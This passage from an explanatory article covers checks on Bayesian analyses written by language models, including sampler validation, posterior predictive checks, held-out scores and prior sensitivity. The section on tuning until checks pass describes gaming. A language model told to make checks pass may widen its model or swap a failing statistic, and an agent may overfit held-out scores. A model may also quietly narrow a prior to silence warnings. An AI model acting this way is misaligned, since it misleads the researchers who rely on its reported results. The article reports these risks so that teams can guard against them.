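Another experiment shows how much the validation contributed. The researchers chose 16 of the models, switched off the code and run-time checks during generation, and had the system write five samplers for each. When they applied the checks afterwards, only 43 of the 80 samplers passed the code checks, and 28 of those also passed at run time, so without the checks 52 samplers that did not meet the system's standard would have been accepted. For one model of count data, four of the five samplers passed the code checks,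 but all four failed at run time. A failure does not always mean the posterior is wrong, because some of the code checks enforce the system's own design rules, such as explaining certain choices in comments.

A stronger language model reduces the need for this help. When the researchers simply asked Opus 4.7 to write each sampler, two programs did not run and 23 had an R-hat of 1.01 or more. With the newer Opus 5, seven had an R-hat that high. Opus 5 still had trouble with several of the harder statistical models.

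Zou and colleagues warn that silent errors can survive all of their checks. They recommend the system mainly for exploratory work. They advise anyone who plans to use a sampler for a confirmatory analysis to run further checks first and, where possible, to compare its results with those from the same model in an established program such as Stan. That comparison would be easy for the pancreatic cancer trial because standard software can fit the model.

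### Correct code can fail, and the wrong model can pass

Correct code can still produce poor diagnostics if the model is weakly identified, meaning that the data cannot separate the effects of two or more parameters. Suppose that in a study of hospital records, nearly all the patients on the new drug attended one hospital and nearly all those on standard therapy attended another. The data then show the combined effect of the drug and the hospital but give little information about either one alone. A large benefit from the drug at a poor hospital fits the data about as well as no benefit at a good one. The chains move slowly between these explanations, so R-hat rises and the effective sample size falls.

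Zou and colleagues' system warns users about possible cases, but they regard reliable automatic diagnosis as an open problem. Using simulated data, a checker can fix one parameter at its true value and rerun the chains, as Stan's guide suggests. If fixing the hospital effect makes the chains agree, weak identification is the likely cause of their earlier disagreement. In that case, plotting the original draws of the two parameters against each other should also show a long, narrow ridge.

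A language model told to remove the warnings may do so by narrowing a prior. This can be a legitimate repair if clinicians have good evidence about the hospitals, but it changes the specification, and the estimate of the drug's effect may then depend mostly on the new prior. The language model should have to report every such change and get approval from the people who wrote the specification.

All of these checks test whether the code computed the stated model. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) note in *Calibration, Not Compilation* that SBC alone cannot detect a mismatch between that model and the real data. Like the planted-effect tests, SBC simulates data under the model's own assumptions. If the model assumes a constant hazard ratio but the drug stops working after a year, the SBC histograms can still be flat, and the four chains can still agree with no divergences.

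## Checking that the Bayesian model fits the data

A model is misspecified if its assumptions do not match how the data arose, even if its code has no bugs. The checker has to compare the model with the real data to find this fault.

Suppose the pancreatic cancer trial also counts the infections each patient has during treatment. Among 100 patients on standard therapy, the counts have a mean of 3 and a variance of 9, and 19 patients have no infections. A language model writes a Bayesian analysis that models the counts with a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for events that happen independently at a constant rate. The code runs without errors, the chains agree, and the estimated mean is 3, which matches the data.

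But the variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean, and the variance of these counts is three times their mean, perhaps because some patients are much frailer than others. The model therefore understates the uncertainty by a factor of about 1.7 (the square root of 3). Suppose 100 patients on the new drug average 2.4 infections, and the variance of their counts is also three times the mean. The Poisson model estimates the ratio of the two infection rates as 0.80, with a 95% interval from about 0.68 to 0.95. Allowing for the extra variance widens the interval to between 0.60 and 1.07, so the drug may make no difference. If the drug had no effect, a Poisson analysis of counts like these would still give a "significant" result in about 26% of trials, instead of 5%.

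### Posterior predictive checks

A posterior predictive check simulates new data from the fitted model and compares them with the real data:

1. Take one draw from the posterior, such as an infection rate of 3.1.
2. Use it to simulate infection counts for 100 patients.
3. Calculate a statistic from the simulated counts, such as their variance.
4. Repeat this for several thousand draws.
5. See where the statistic from the real data falls among the simulated ones.

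In symbols, y is the real data, y_rep is a simulated dataset, and θ stands for the model's parameters. The simulated data come from the posterior predictive distribution:

p(y_rep | y) = ∫ p(y_rep | θ) × p(θ | y) dθ

The integral averages the model's predictions over all values of θ, weighted by their posterior probability. For a statistic T, the posterior predictive p-value is:

p = probability that T(y_rep) ≥ T(y)

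The checker estimates the posterior predictive p-value as the share of datasets simulated from the fitted model in which a chosen statistic is at least as large as in the real data. A value close to 0 or 1 means that the model rarely reproduces the feature of the data that the statistic measures.

The table compares the Poisson model with a negative binomial model, which has an extra parameter that lets the variance exceed the mean. The ranges are one standard deviation either side, with the parameters fixed at their best-fitting values. Including uncertainty about the parameters would make the ranges somewhat wider.

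| Statistic | Real data | Poisson model expects | Negative binomial model expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3 | 3 ± 0.17 | 3 ± 0.30 |
| Variance | 9 | 3 ± 0.46 | 9 ± 2.2 |
| Patients with no infections | 19 | 5 ± 2.2 | 19 ± 3.9 |

A variance of 9 is 13 standard deviations above what the Poisson model predicts, so none of 4,000 simulated datasets would reach it. The number of patients without infections is also far higher than predicted. The mean, however, gives a p-value of about 0.5, which looks like a perfect fit. This is because the model's only parameter is estimated from the mean, so the model will reproduce the mean of almost any set of counts. A check is useful only if it uses a statistic the model could get wrong, such as the variance or the number of patients without infections.

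Plots can show the same problem. Stan's *Posterior and Prior Predictive Checks*, a chapter of its user guide, fits a Poisson model to data from a negative binomial distribution and plots the original data beside several simulated datasets. The original stands out because the simulated data are more symmetric and less spread out.

### Held-out predictive density

Another way to test a model is to fit it to some of the patients and see how much probability it gives to the results of the others. The average of these log probabilities is the held-out predictive density:

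score = (1 ÷ n) × Σᵢ log[(1 ÷ S) × Σₛ p(yᵢ | θₛ)]

Here n is the number of held-out patients and S is the number of posterior draws. For each patient, the inner sum averages the probability of that patient's actual result over the draws. Higher scores are better, and on average no model can score higher than the distribution that generated the data. The score drops when predictions are too narrow, because some actual results then have probabilities near zero, and when they are too wide, because ordinary results then have low probabilities.

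For a patient with three infections, the Poisson model does better, giving that count a probability of 22% compared with 12% for the negative binomial. It gives a count of ten infections a probability of 0.08%, compared with 1.2% for the negative binomial. If the counts follow the negative binomial distribution, the average scores are about −2.62 for the Poisson model and −2.23 for the negative binomial. Over 100 held-out patients, the gap of 0.39 adds up to about 39, with a standard error of about 14.

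Few trials can spare 100 patients for this. Leave-one-out cross-validation predicts each patient from all the others, so that every patient serves as a test case once:

leave-one-out score = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | all the data except yᵢ)

This does not usually require 100 refits. Software can approximate the posterior without patient i by reusing the draws from the full posterior and giving more weight to those that fit that patient poorly. In *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, McLatchie and Vehtari (2023) advise extra care when two models' total scores differ by less than about 4, because the standard error may then be too small.

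These scores are useful only for comparing models. The checker can't tell whether an average of −2.62 is good or bad until another model scores −2.23 on the same patients, so the checker needs at least one reasonable alternative.

### Two hundred faulty cases

Xu and colleagues measured how well such checks find faults that ordinary software tests miss. They paired a correct program with a faulty one 20 times and ran each pair on ten simulated datasets, which gave 200 faulty cases. These covered 14 types of fault, including a Poisson model for overdispersed counts, a missing variable, and a model that ignored differences between groups. Every faulty program ran and returned results.

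A unit test automatically checks that a piece of code works. In this study, a program passed if it compiled, ran, and returned finite numbers in the right format. The researchers compared this test with four kinds of statistical check, including R-hat and the other sampler diagnostics, simulation-based calibration (SBC), and posterior predictive checks of the mean, standard deviation, maximum and number of zeros.

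| Check | Faulty cases flagged | Correct cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unit test | 0% | 0% |
| SBC alone | 5% | 5% |
| Sampler diagnostics alone | 6% | 2% |
| Posterior predictive checks alone | 56% | 0% |
| Held-out density alone, compared with the correct program | 59% | 0% |
| Predictive checks, sampler diagnostics and SBC | 62% | 2% |
| The same, plus held-out density compared with a simple regression | 68% | 2% |
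| The same, plus held-out density compared with the best of several standard models | 78% | 2% |
| Predictive checks, sampler diagnostics, and held-out density compared with the correct program | 88% | 2% |

As expected, simulation-based calibration (SBC) flagged correct and faulty programs equally often, so it did not help detect these faults. Posterior predictive checks and held-out density each caught a little over half of the faults, but often different ones, so together they caught 88%.

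Nobody analysing a new trial has the correct program, so the relevant range is 62% to 78%. Reaching 78% takes little extra work. The researchers fitted a small library of standard models and flagged any program that scored more than 0.15 per observation below the best of them. The Poisson model for infections falls short by 0.39, so this rule would flag it if the library included a negative binomial model.

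A failed check can also suggest what is wrong. For instance, too many zeros may mean that the model needs a separate group of patients who can never have the event. Using simple rules like this, Xu and colleagues correctly identified the type of fault in 61% of the cases they had detected. Most of their errors came from confusing faults that all made the simulated data vary too little.

The false alarm rate is probably higher than 2% for harder models. The researchers left out some model families, such as mixtures of several distributions, because the sampler failed even on the correct program. In those cases, the checks cannot distinguish a wrong model from a failed computation.

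### Programs written from scratch

The researchers had planted these faults themselves, so they also asked nine language models to write programs from neutral descriptions of a task. Each language model wrote 45 programs. Among the programs that ran, the share with a misspecified statistical model ranged from 15% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 47% for GPT-4o mini, with GPT-5.1 at 34%. The unit tests caught none of these misspecifications. Newer language models may do better, but the common faults were familiar ones: the wrong distribution, no allowance for overdispersion, and formulas that the sampler could not handle.

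Xu and colleagues then gave the models different kinds of feedback and up to three attempts to repair their misspecified programs. The results below combine 98 programs written by the seven more capable models.

| Feedback | Programs repaired |
|---|---|
| Results of the statistical checks | 84% |
| Code review by another language model | 71% |
| A general checklist for Bayesian analysis | 63% |
| "All tests pass", with a summary of the data | 46% |
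| No specific feedback | 46% |
| "All tests pass" | 36% |

The statistical feedback described the problem, for example that the data were much more spread out than the model predicted, but not how to fix it. The language model that reviewed the code also received a summary of the data, but no measurement of how badly the program fitted them.

The 84% may be optimistic for a new study, because Xu and colleagues' rule for ending the repairs also compares the program's held-out density with that of the correct program, which a new study would not have. Statistical feedback helps only if the model can use it. GPT-4o mini, which the combined results exclude, repaired 18% of its programs with the diagnostics and 41% without any feedback.

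### Why a passing test can make matters worse

Without specific feedback, the models were told only that the program might be misspecified and that they should correct it, and they often looked for a weakness and found one. The message "All tests pass" seems to have led them to treat the program as needing no changes. In a separate experiment with planted faults, the models repaired 36% of programs without specific feedback and 27% when told that the tests had passed, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003). For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 75% and 25%, although each is based on only 12 attempts.

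The models were wrong to find the test reassuring. By Bayes' rule, a result that is equally likely for correct and faulty programs should not change anyone's opinion. If 34% of the programs that run are misspecified, as with GPT-5.1, then 34% of those that pass the unit tests are misspecified too. Passing the statistical checks is real evidence. If the checks catch 78% of faults and wrongly flag 2% of correct programs, the share of misspecified programs among those that pass is:

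(0.34 × 0.22) ÷ (0.34 × 0.22 + 0.66 × 0.98) ≈ 10%

People may make the same mistake when they read "all 40 tests passed" above a model's analysis. The message should include what the tests covered, for example, "The code runs and returns a result for every patient. Nobody has yet checked whether the Poisson distribution suits the data."

### Statistics that miss the fault

Some faults leave the usual statistics unchanged. In the benchmark, the checks caught only 26% of the programs that used the wrong formula to turn a patient's characteristics into a probability or a rate. Such a program might be wrong about patients on the highest dose but still predict correctly that 20% of all patients will have a side effect, so the overall mean and variance would look fine.

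Posterior predictive checks should use statistics that suit the model and the clinical question. *CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to choose them. GPT-4 Turbo read a description of the data and the code for the statistical model, then wrote small functions to calculate statistics that might expose a fault. Ordinary code then ran the checks, so the language model could not invent a discrepancy. In simulations with known faults, this method found more of them than a fixed check of the mean and variance at the same false alarm rate.

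Many of the useful statistics compared subgroups. In data on radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses, one function compared the spread of measurements from basements with that from first floors. For the infection counts, the equivalent would be to check the variance and the number of zeros separately in each arm and each hospital.

Running many checks creates false alarms. If 24 independent statistics each had a 5% chance of failing by luck, at least one would fail 71% of the time. Li and colleagues therefore used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of statistics. With 24 statistics, one would fail only if its p-value were below about 0.002.

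### A model wide enough to hide its fault

A model can also pass because its predictions are so vague that almost any data would fit them. Suppose patients at one hospital have an average blood pressure of 130, those at another average 150, and the standard deviation within each hospital is 10. A model that ignores the hospitals will estimate an average of 140 and a standard deviation of about 14. Its simulated data will match the mean and spread of the real data, and a histogram of the real data won't reveal the two groups because it will have a single peak. But the model's prediction for a typical patient will be off by 10 points at each hospital.

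Checking the mean at each hospital would reveal this immediately. Held-out density would reveal it only if someone also fits a model that includes the hospitals, which scores about 0.35 higher per patient. Xu and colleagues detected 80% of the programs that ignored such groups and attributed the misses to this effect.

### Two causes with the same predictions

Predictive checks cannot distinguish between two models that make the same predictions. Suppose inflammation and fatigue have a correlation of 0.5 in a group of patients. One program assumes that inflammation causes fatigue, and another assumes that fatigue causes inflammation. If both variables follow normal distributions, the two programs can fit the data equally well and simulate identical datasets. Yet a drug that reduces inflammation would relieve fatigue only if the first program is right. *When Everyone Can Build a Model* (van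 Aalst, Ribeiro and Matuszyńska, 2026) explains that collecting more data of the same kind cannot show which program is right.

The model that predicts better may give the wrong answer about a treatment. In *Paradoxical Collider Effect in the Analysis of Non-Communicable Disease Epidemiological Data*, Luque-Fernandez, Schomaker and colleagues (2018) simulated people in whom each extra gram of dietary sodium raises blood pressure by 1.05 points. Sodium and blood pressure both increase the amount of protein in the urine, which makes urinary protein a collider, a variable that two others both affect.

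A regression that adjusts for age recovers the true effect of about 1.05. If the analyst also adjusts for urinary protein, the equations behind the simulation imply an estimate of about −0.91, as if salt lowered blood pressure. Among people with the same amount of urinary protein, those who eat more salt tend to have lower blood pressure, because otherwise their protein would be higher. An agent that chose models by predictive fit would confidently pick this wrong model, because urinary protein predicts blood pressure very well. Including it cuts the typical prediction error by more than half and raises the held-out score by about 0.8 per person, twice the advantage of the negative binomial model over the Poisson.

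van Aalst and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation of a drug that lowers blood pressure. The set of variables with the best fit led to a model in which a higher dose raised it.

The difference can show up when the data come from an experiment. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) gives an example of two models trained on observational data to predict lung cancer. The model that included a collider, lung volume, predicted slightly better in another observational study, but the model without it predicted better in a randomised trial.

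In a randomised trial, the risk comes mainly from adjusting for variables measured after treatment began, such as tumour size at six months. A clinician and a statistician should choose the adjustment variables based on what could cause what, and list them in the specification. They should not change that list to improve a predictive score.

### Using the same data twice

An ordinary posterior predictive check uses the real data both to fit the model and to test it. Fitting pulls the model towards the data, so the simulated datasets resemble the real one more than they should. *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (Tesso and Vehtari, 2026) explains that the p-values therefore tend to cluster around 0.5, even when the model is right. With a threshold of 0.05, a correct model is flagged less than 5% of the time, but the check also misses more faults. The Poisson model's result for the mean is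 an extreme case, because that p-value will be close to 0.5 whatever the data.

*Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism* (Moran, Blei and Ranganath, 2019) gives an example with 50 simulated observations and 100 explanatory variables, so a flexible model could fit the random noise almost perfectly. When the prior allowed very large effects, the model fitted the noise and estimated the effects badly. It still passed the ordinary check, but it failed a check on data that had not been used to fit it.

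Holding data back leaves a smaller sample for fitting the model, which can make faults harder to detect. Leave-one-out methods reduce this problem. For each patient, the checker uses the model fitted to everyone else to calculate the probability of a result at or below the actual one. For continuous measurements and a suitable model, these values should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the model's predictions are too narrow, too many values will be close to 0 or 1. Counts need a slightly different version. Tesso and Vehtari proved that the values are not independent, because each prediction uses nearly the same data, so standard tests for an even spread reject too rarely. They propose tests that account for this dependence.

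In the infection example, the misfit is large enough for the ordinary check to detect. Holding data back matters more for flexible models with many parameters that are fitted to few patients.

### When a model tunes its program until the checks pass

Held-out data lose their value if an agent keeps using them, as *AutoStan* (Dürr, 2026) shows. In this system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a program in Stan, ran it, and received its score on held-out data along with the sampler diagnostics. Claude kept each change that improved the score and reversed the others. It stopped after three changes in a row without improvement, or after 20 versions.

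This worked well on data with extreme outliers. Claude began with a straight line and reached a model with a curve, varying noise and a separate component for the outliers. Dürr reports the negative of the held-out density, so lower is better. The score fell from 2.16 to 1.23, and the true model would have scored 1.14.

On another dataset, Claude's best program scored 1.401, slightly better than the true model's 1.404. A program cannot be better than the truth, and Dürr attributes the difference to mild overfitting of the test data. Claude never saw those data, but each score gave it a little information about them. On a third dataset, Claude added a bend to a relationship that was straight, and the score improved from 1.284 to 1.274. Over 75 test observations, that gain adds up to only about 0.8, and McLatchie and Vehtari advise care even at a difference of 4.

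The more versions an agent tries, the better the best one will look by luck. If K models are equally good, McLatchie and Vehtari estimate that the best of them will appear to beat a baseline model by about:

σ × Φ⁻¹((K − 0.5) ÷ K)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the chance differences in total score, and a standard normal variable falls below Φ⁻¹(q) with probability q. If σ is 3, the best of two models will seem about 2 points better than the baseline, the best of 20 about 6 points, and the best of 100 about 8 points. The formula assumes that the models' scores vary independently. If an agent builds each version on the previous winner, these chance gains can add up at every step.

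Posterior predictive checks have the same weakness. A language model told to make them pass might fix the distribution, but it might also widen the model until it covers anything, or replace a failed statistic with one that passes. A team can guard against this in several ways:

- Write the statistics and thresholds into the specification before the model sees any results.
- Keep every version of the program with its scores, including those the model discarded.
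- Set aside some patients whose results neither the model nor its scoring program uses, and test the final version on them once.
- Check any change that improves the fit only slightly against clinical knowledge.

In a confirmatory trial, it is safest to choose the statistical model before anyone sees the outcomes. For example, the specification could require a negative binomial model if the variance of the infection counts, with both arms combined, exceeds a stated limit. Then neither the language model nor anyone else can pick whichever statistical model favours the drug.

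### Averaging many programs

Instead of searching for one best program, Domke (2025), in *Large Language Bayes*, combined the results of many. A language model typically wrote 1,024 Stan programs from the same plain description of a problem. The system discarded those that did not run and averaged the posteriors of the rest. Each program's weight depended on its marginal likelihood, the probability it gave to the observed data before fitting, averaged over its prior:

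weight of a program = its marginal likelihood ÷ the sum of all the programs' marginal likelihoods

In one example, a user had recorded 22 days of weather, with rain on eight of them, including the last three. The question was whether it would rain the next day. Some programs treated the days as independent and predicted about 36%, while others accounted for the tendency of rainy days to follow each other. A simple average of the 960 programs that ran gave 57%, and the weighted average gave 79%.

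One program received most of the weight in that average, and in an example about opinion polls, one program received almost all the weight. An average over hundreds of programs can therefore depend on one program's assumptions. The weights also show only which programs did better than others. If all 1,024 programs used a Poisson distribution for the infection counts, the weighted average's interval would be too narrow, and a posterior predictive check of the variance would still be necessary.

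## Checking what the prior did to the posterior

A Bayesian analysis can have a suitable model and a reliable sampler and still take most of its answer from the prior. A language model can supply a prior mean and standard deviation for any quantity within seconds, and the posterior alone does not show how much they contributed. For a single treatment effect, a checker can work this out with a calculator.

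### Precision weighting

If the prior and the likelihood both follow normal distributions (bell curves), the posterior does too, and its mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the estimate from the data. Each is weighted by its precision, which is 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation (SD). For the data, the SD is the standard error of the estimate.

posterior precision = prior precision + data precision

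posterior mean = (prior precision × prior mean + data precision × data estimate) ÷ posterior precision

posterior SD = 1 ÷ √(posterior precision)

Hazard ratios have to go through this calculation as logarithms. For the pancreatic cancer trial, it has four steps:

1. The data gave an HR of 0.70, whose logarithm is −0.357, with a standard error of 0.145. The data precision is 1 ÷ 0.145², or about 47.8.
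2. The prior is centred on an HR of 1, whose logarithm is 0, and 95% of its probability lies between 0.50 and 2.0. Its SD is therefore ln 2 ÷ 1.96, or 0.354, and its precision is 8.0.
3. The posterior precision is 55.8, and the posterior mean is 47.8 × (−0.357) ÷ 55.8 = −0.306, which is an HR of 0.74.
4. The posterior SD is 0.134, which gives a 95% interval from 0.57 to 0.96.

The sampler gave the same result. A result of 0.85 would have meant that the sampler had used a different prior from the one in the specification or that something else had gone wrong. The normal approximation works well with 191 deaths but less well with 20, so small differences between it and the sampler do not matter in a small trial.

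### What a prior is worth in patients

Few clinicians can tell whether an SD of 0.354 on the log scale is a strong opinion. The prior effective sample size translates it into patients or events. In a trial with equal arms, the standard error of the log HR is about 2 ÷ √events, so a prior with a given SD is worth:

events = 4 ÷ SD²

The trial's prior carries as much information as about 32 deaths (4 ÷ 0.354²). The real data contain 191 deaths, so the prior supplies about 14% of the information in the posterior. Since 57% of the trial's patients died, 32 deaths correspond to about 56 patients.

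The FDA's draft guidance on Bayesian trials suggests comparing this figure with the planned size of the trial. It also notes that there are several ways to calculate the figure, and that a sponsor should report it over the whole range of plausible results. The figure has no single value for a prior that adapts to the data, such as a mixture.

### When the prior and the data disagree

Suppose a language model had proposed a much more optimistic prior for the same trial, centred on an HR of 0.40 with 95% of its probability between 0.30 and 0.53. Its SD is 0.145, so it carries as much information as about 190 deaths, the same as the whole trial. Precision weighting gives a posterior HR of 0.53, with an interval from 0.43 to 0.65. That interval excludes both the prior's centre and the estimate from the data, and it is narrower than the interval from either source alone, because the formula adds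 the two precisions whether or not the sources agree.

The statistician George Box proposed a check for this in 1980. It asks how surprising the data would be if the prior were right:

z = (data estimate − prior mean) ÷ √(prior SD² + standard error²)

The denominator combines the uncertainty about the true effect with the random error of the trial. With the original prior, z is −0.357 ÷ 0.382, or −0.93, and a difference at least that large would occur 35% of the time. With the optimistic prior, z is 2.73 and the probability is 0.6%. The optimistic prior clearly conflicts with the data, and any report of the posterior of 0.53 should explain that conflict.

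When the prior and the data disagree, the check cannot show which is wrong. *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (Riegler, Hellton and colleagues, 2025) compared model-written priors with a well-known heart disease dataset in which 46% of people had the disease, far more than in the general population. Some of the disagreement could have come from how the hospital sample was collected rather than from the priors.

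For models with many parameters, the general version of Box's idea is a prior predictive check, which means simulating patients from the prior instead of the posterior and judging whether they look realistic. This needs no real data, so a clinician can do it before the trial ends, and it often exposes problems with priors that look harmless as formulas. For example, a normal prior on the log HR with a mean of 0 and an SD of 10 gives a 50% chance that the HR is either above 850 or below 1/850, even though it looks suitably vague.

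Even an expert may be unable to judge a model-written prior from its parameters alone. Arai, Selby and colleagues (2025), in *How many patients could we save with LLM priors?*, asked two models for priors on the number of adverse events per patient at each site of a prostate cancer trial. The models had to answer with two numbers that control a pair of distributions. One sample answer from Llama 3.3 was 0.5 and 0.1, and one from MedGemma, a medical model, was 0.1 and 1.0. Under the formulas for those distributions, the first answer implies a typical average of 0.2 events per patient and the second implies 10. An oncologist could probably reject at least one of those averages immediately.

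### Refitting under other priors

The most direct way to learn how a prior affected the posterior is to change the prior and rerun the analysis, which is called a prior sensitivity analysis. It should include a nearly flat prior, so that the posterior depends almost entirely on the data, and a sceptical prior that a doubtful colleague would accept.

| Prior for the pancreatic cancer trial | Worth in deaths | Posterior HR (95% interval) | Probability that the drug helps |
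|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly flat | About 0 | 0.70 (0.53 to 0.93) | 99.3% |
| Original: centred on 1, from 0.50 to 2.0 | 32 | 0.74 (0.57 to 0.96) | 98.9% |
| Sceptical: centred on 1, from 0.75 to 1.33 | 186 | 0.83 (0.68 to 1.02) | 96.0% |
| Optimistic: centred on 0.40, from 0.30 to 0.53 | 190 | 0.53 (0.43 to 0.65) | Over 99.9% |

If success requires a probability of 98%, the trial succeeds under three of these priors and fails under the sceptical one. Whether that matters depends on how reasonable the sceptical prior is, which is easier to discuss as a tipping point. By the same formulas, a prior centred on no effect would have to carry as much information as about 111 deaths before the 95% interval included 1. The team can then ask whether anybody has grounds for that much scepticism, such as several failed trials of similar drugs.

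The alternative priors must differ enough to test whether the posterior depends on the prior. Five chatbot priors that are all centred near 1 with similar widths will give five similar posteriors, which is little evidence of what any other prior would do. Before looking at the results, the checker should also predict roughly how far each posterior will move, because a posterior that doesn't move when it should can be a sign of a problem.

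### Six chatbot priors and 28 patients

A November 2025 report compared survival under two therapies in 28 patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. Three chatbots each proposed two priors for the hazard ratio, and a radiation oncologist judged them sensible. The researchers then fitted a standard Bayesian survival model under each prior, and the posterior barely changed from one prior to another.

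With so few patients, the priors should have moved the posteriors a lot. Under a nearly flat prior, the posterior log hazard ratio (HR) had an SD of 0.60 and a mean of about 1.016, which corresponds to an HR of 2.76. This is close to the result from the data alone. In a balanced comparison, an SD on the log HR scale corresponds to about 4 ÷ SD² events, so the data carry about as much information as 11 events. One of the priors, from xAI's Grok, had a mean of 0.068 and an SD of 0.093. It carries as much information as roughly 460 events, about 42 times as much as the data.

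Precision weighting then gives:

posterior mean = (115.6 × 0.068 + 2.78 × 1.016) ÷ (115.6 + 2.78) ≈ 0.090

That is an HR of about 1.09. The same calculation for one of ChatGPT's priors gives 1.73. The report's results table has much higher figures for both.

| Prior | HR expected from the report's table of priors | HR in the report's table of results |
|---|---|---|
| Grok, informative | 1.09 (0.91 to 1.31) | 2.71 (0.997 to 9.37) |
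| ChatGPT | 1.73 (1.02 to 2.93) | 2.74 (1.02 to 9.61) |

The normal approximation is rough with 28 patients, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of this size. An HR of 2.71 is ten SDs above the centre of Grok's prior. There are several other possible causes:

- One of the tables could contain a misprint, or give the priors on a different scale from the one the code used.
- The code could have read the SD as something else. BUGS and JAGS, two older Bayesian programs, expect a precision in that position. A precision of 0.093 is an SD of about 3.3, which is nearly flat.
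- The code could have attached the prior to a different coefficient, or kept the previous prior when it moved on to the next one.
- The results could come from an earlier run with other priors.

The two tables alone cannot show which of these happened, if any did. Someone with the code could find out quickly by running the sampler with no patient data. It should then return the prior, which for Grok is an HR of 1.07 with an interval from 0.89 to 1.28.

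The researchers treated the six refits as a test of the posterior's stability and concluded that, for this analysis, chatbot priors are preferable to the slow and unreliable process of eliciting priors from oncologists. If the printed priors are the ones they used, the stability doesn't support that conclusion. If the priors had had their full effect, the choice of chatbot would have mattered a great deal, because one posterior would suggest almost no difference between the therapies and the other would suggest a 73% higher rate of death with one of them.

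Some of the usual checks would have missed the discrepancy. For ChatGPT's prior, the calculated and printed intervals both start at 1.02, and the probability that the HR is above 1 is about 98% by calculation and nearly the same in print, so a reader who checked only whether the interval excluded 1 would have noticed nothing. Box's check would not have helped either. For Grok's prior, it gives a z of 1.56 and a probability of 12%, which does not signal a conflict. Data worth 11 events are so imprecise that they contradict almost no prior, so a prior can pass this check and still determine the whole answer.

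The oncologist's approval is also weaker evidence than it seems. An HR between 0.89 and 1.28 may well be a sensible expectation for two established treatments, but an expert who looks at a curve mostly judges where it is centred and may not realise how much weight it will carry. This prior counts for as much as a randomised trial in which 460 patients died, so it would be better to ask the oncologist whether they would trust it as much as such a trial.

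### Right directions, wrong widths

Language models seem to get the direction of most effects right. Riegler and colleagues asked Claude Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a small ChatGPT model for priors on six risk factors for heart disease and eight influences on the strength of concrete. Their long prompt required two sets of priors, one moderately informative and one weak, with a justification for every number. The moderately informative priors all had the right direction. For example, they implied that men have a higher risk of heart disease than women and that water weakens concrete.

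The widths were much less reliable. All three models assigned more confidence to their moderately informative priors for heart disease (60% to 65%) than to their weak ones, but many of the moderately informative priors were too narrow to fit the data. ChatGPT's weak priors were instead extremely wide and centred on zero, so they left out information the model evidently had.

Riegler and colleagues scored each prior with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly the prior covers the estimate from the data and its uncertainty. A prior scores higher, meaning worse, if it is in the wrong place or too vague. In the pancreatic cancer trial, the original prior would score about 1.0, a prior with an SD of 10 would score 3.7, and the optimistic prior would score 7.4. Claude's weak priors did best on heart disease, with an average of 1.07, but on concrete the moderately informative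 priors from Gemini and Claude beat their weak ones. Nobody could have known in advance which set to use. Choosing a prior by this score and then using it on the same data would also be a mistake, because the prior would no longer be independent of them.

None of the priors improved predictions significantly in either dataset. Riegler and colleagues expected this because both datasets were large enough to outweigh the priors.

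*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) found even clearer overconfidence in a test of eleven models on 400 questions with known answers, such as the share of Americans with a certain health condition. Each model gave an estimate and a 95% interval, but the intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. Larger models did better, with Claude Opus 4.5 at about 43% and the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 at about 10%. More time to reason did not consistently help, and web search made the predictions of two of the more accurate models significantly worse.

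The models did worst on a US health survey, where their median prediction was 18% and the true median was 40%, so their central estimates were wrong as well as their interval widths. These models are no longer the newest, and the questions concerned population statistics rather than treatment effects, but the results suggest how cautiously to treat a stated SD. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a 95% interval that contains the true value only 44% of the time is about 3.4 times too narrow. Widening Grok's SD of 0.093 by that factor would reduce the information in its prior from the equivalent of roughly 460 events to about 41.

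Hobor and colleagues corrected the intervals with conformal prediction. For questions with known answers, the method divides each error by the width of the model's interval and finds the value that 95% of these ratios stay below. It then uses that value to widen the intervals for new questions. This brought coverage close to 95% for most combinations of model and topic. The method works only if the new questions resemble the old ones, so a team would need completed trials in the same field, preferably with results the model has not seen.

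### Twenty answers that count as one

Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, found that the average of 20 answers from a language model was no closer to the truth than a single answer. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model used for most of the tests, for a mean and an SD for each coefficient in a regression. They then compared the means with coefficients that were estimated from much more data or known in advance. The errors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 between repeated answers, between differently worded prompts and between the two companies' models.

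Multiplying the answers together as if they came from independent experts makes matters worse. If 20 answers each have an SD of 0.30, each carries about as much information as 44 events. Adding their precisions gives an SD of 0.067, equivalent to about 890 events. But if the answers have a correlation of 0.95, all 20 carry barely more information than one, by the formula for correlated runs. Zou and Liu recommend averaging the means and the variances, then adding the variance between the means, which keeps the combined prior from being narrower than the typical answer.

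Much of the shared error arose because the language models tended to report the effect of each variable alone, whereas a regression coefficient measures the effect of one variable with the others held fixed. In a clinical regression that includes both age and blood pressure, this mistake would count part of the effect of age a second time, under blood pressure. On one housing dataset, it accounted for 97% of the squared error. Neither a clearer prompt nor a mathematical correction fixed it. The error should be smaller for the treatment effect in a randomised trial, because randomisation balances the other variables between the arms.

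Zou and Liu also hid the variable names. Without the names, Claude returned a mean of 0 and an SD of 1 every time, and Gemini's means were at or near zero. Any useful information in the priors therefore comes from the names, and a specification that calls a variable "X7" will not get an informative prior. This does not show whether the priors come from reasoning about the variables or from recall of published results. Gemini's priors did help on New York house sales from May and June 2026, which could not have been in its training data.

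A language model's memory is a particular problem when someone reanalyses a published trial. If the trial's results were in its training data, the prior it suggests may already reflect them, and the posterior would then count the same patients twice.

### How much elicited priors help

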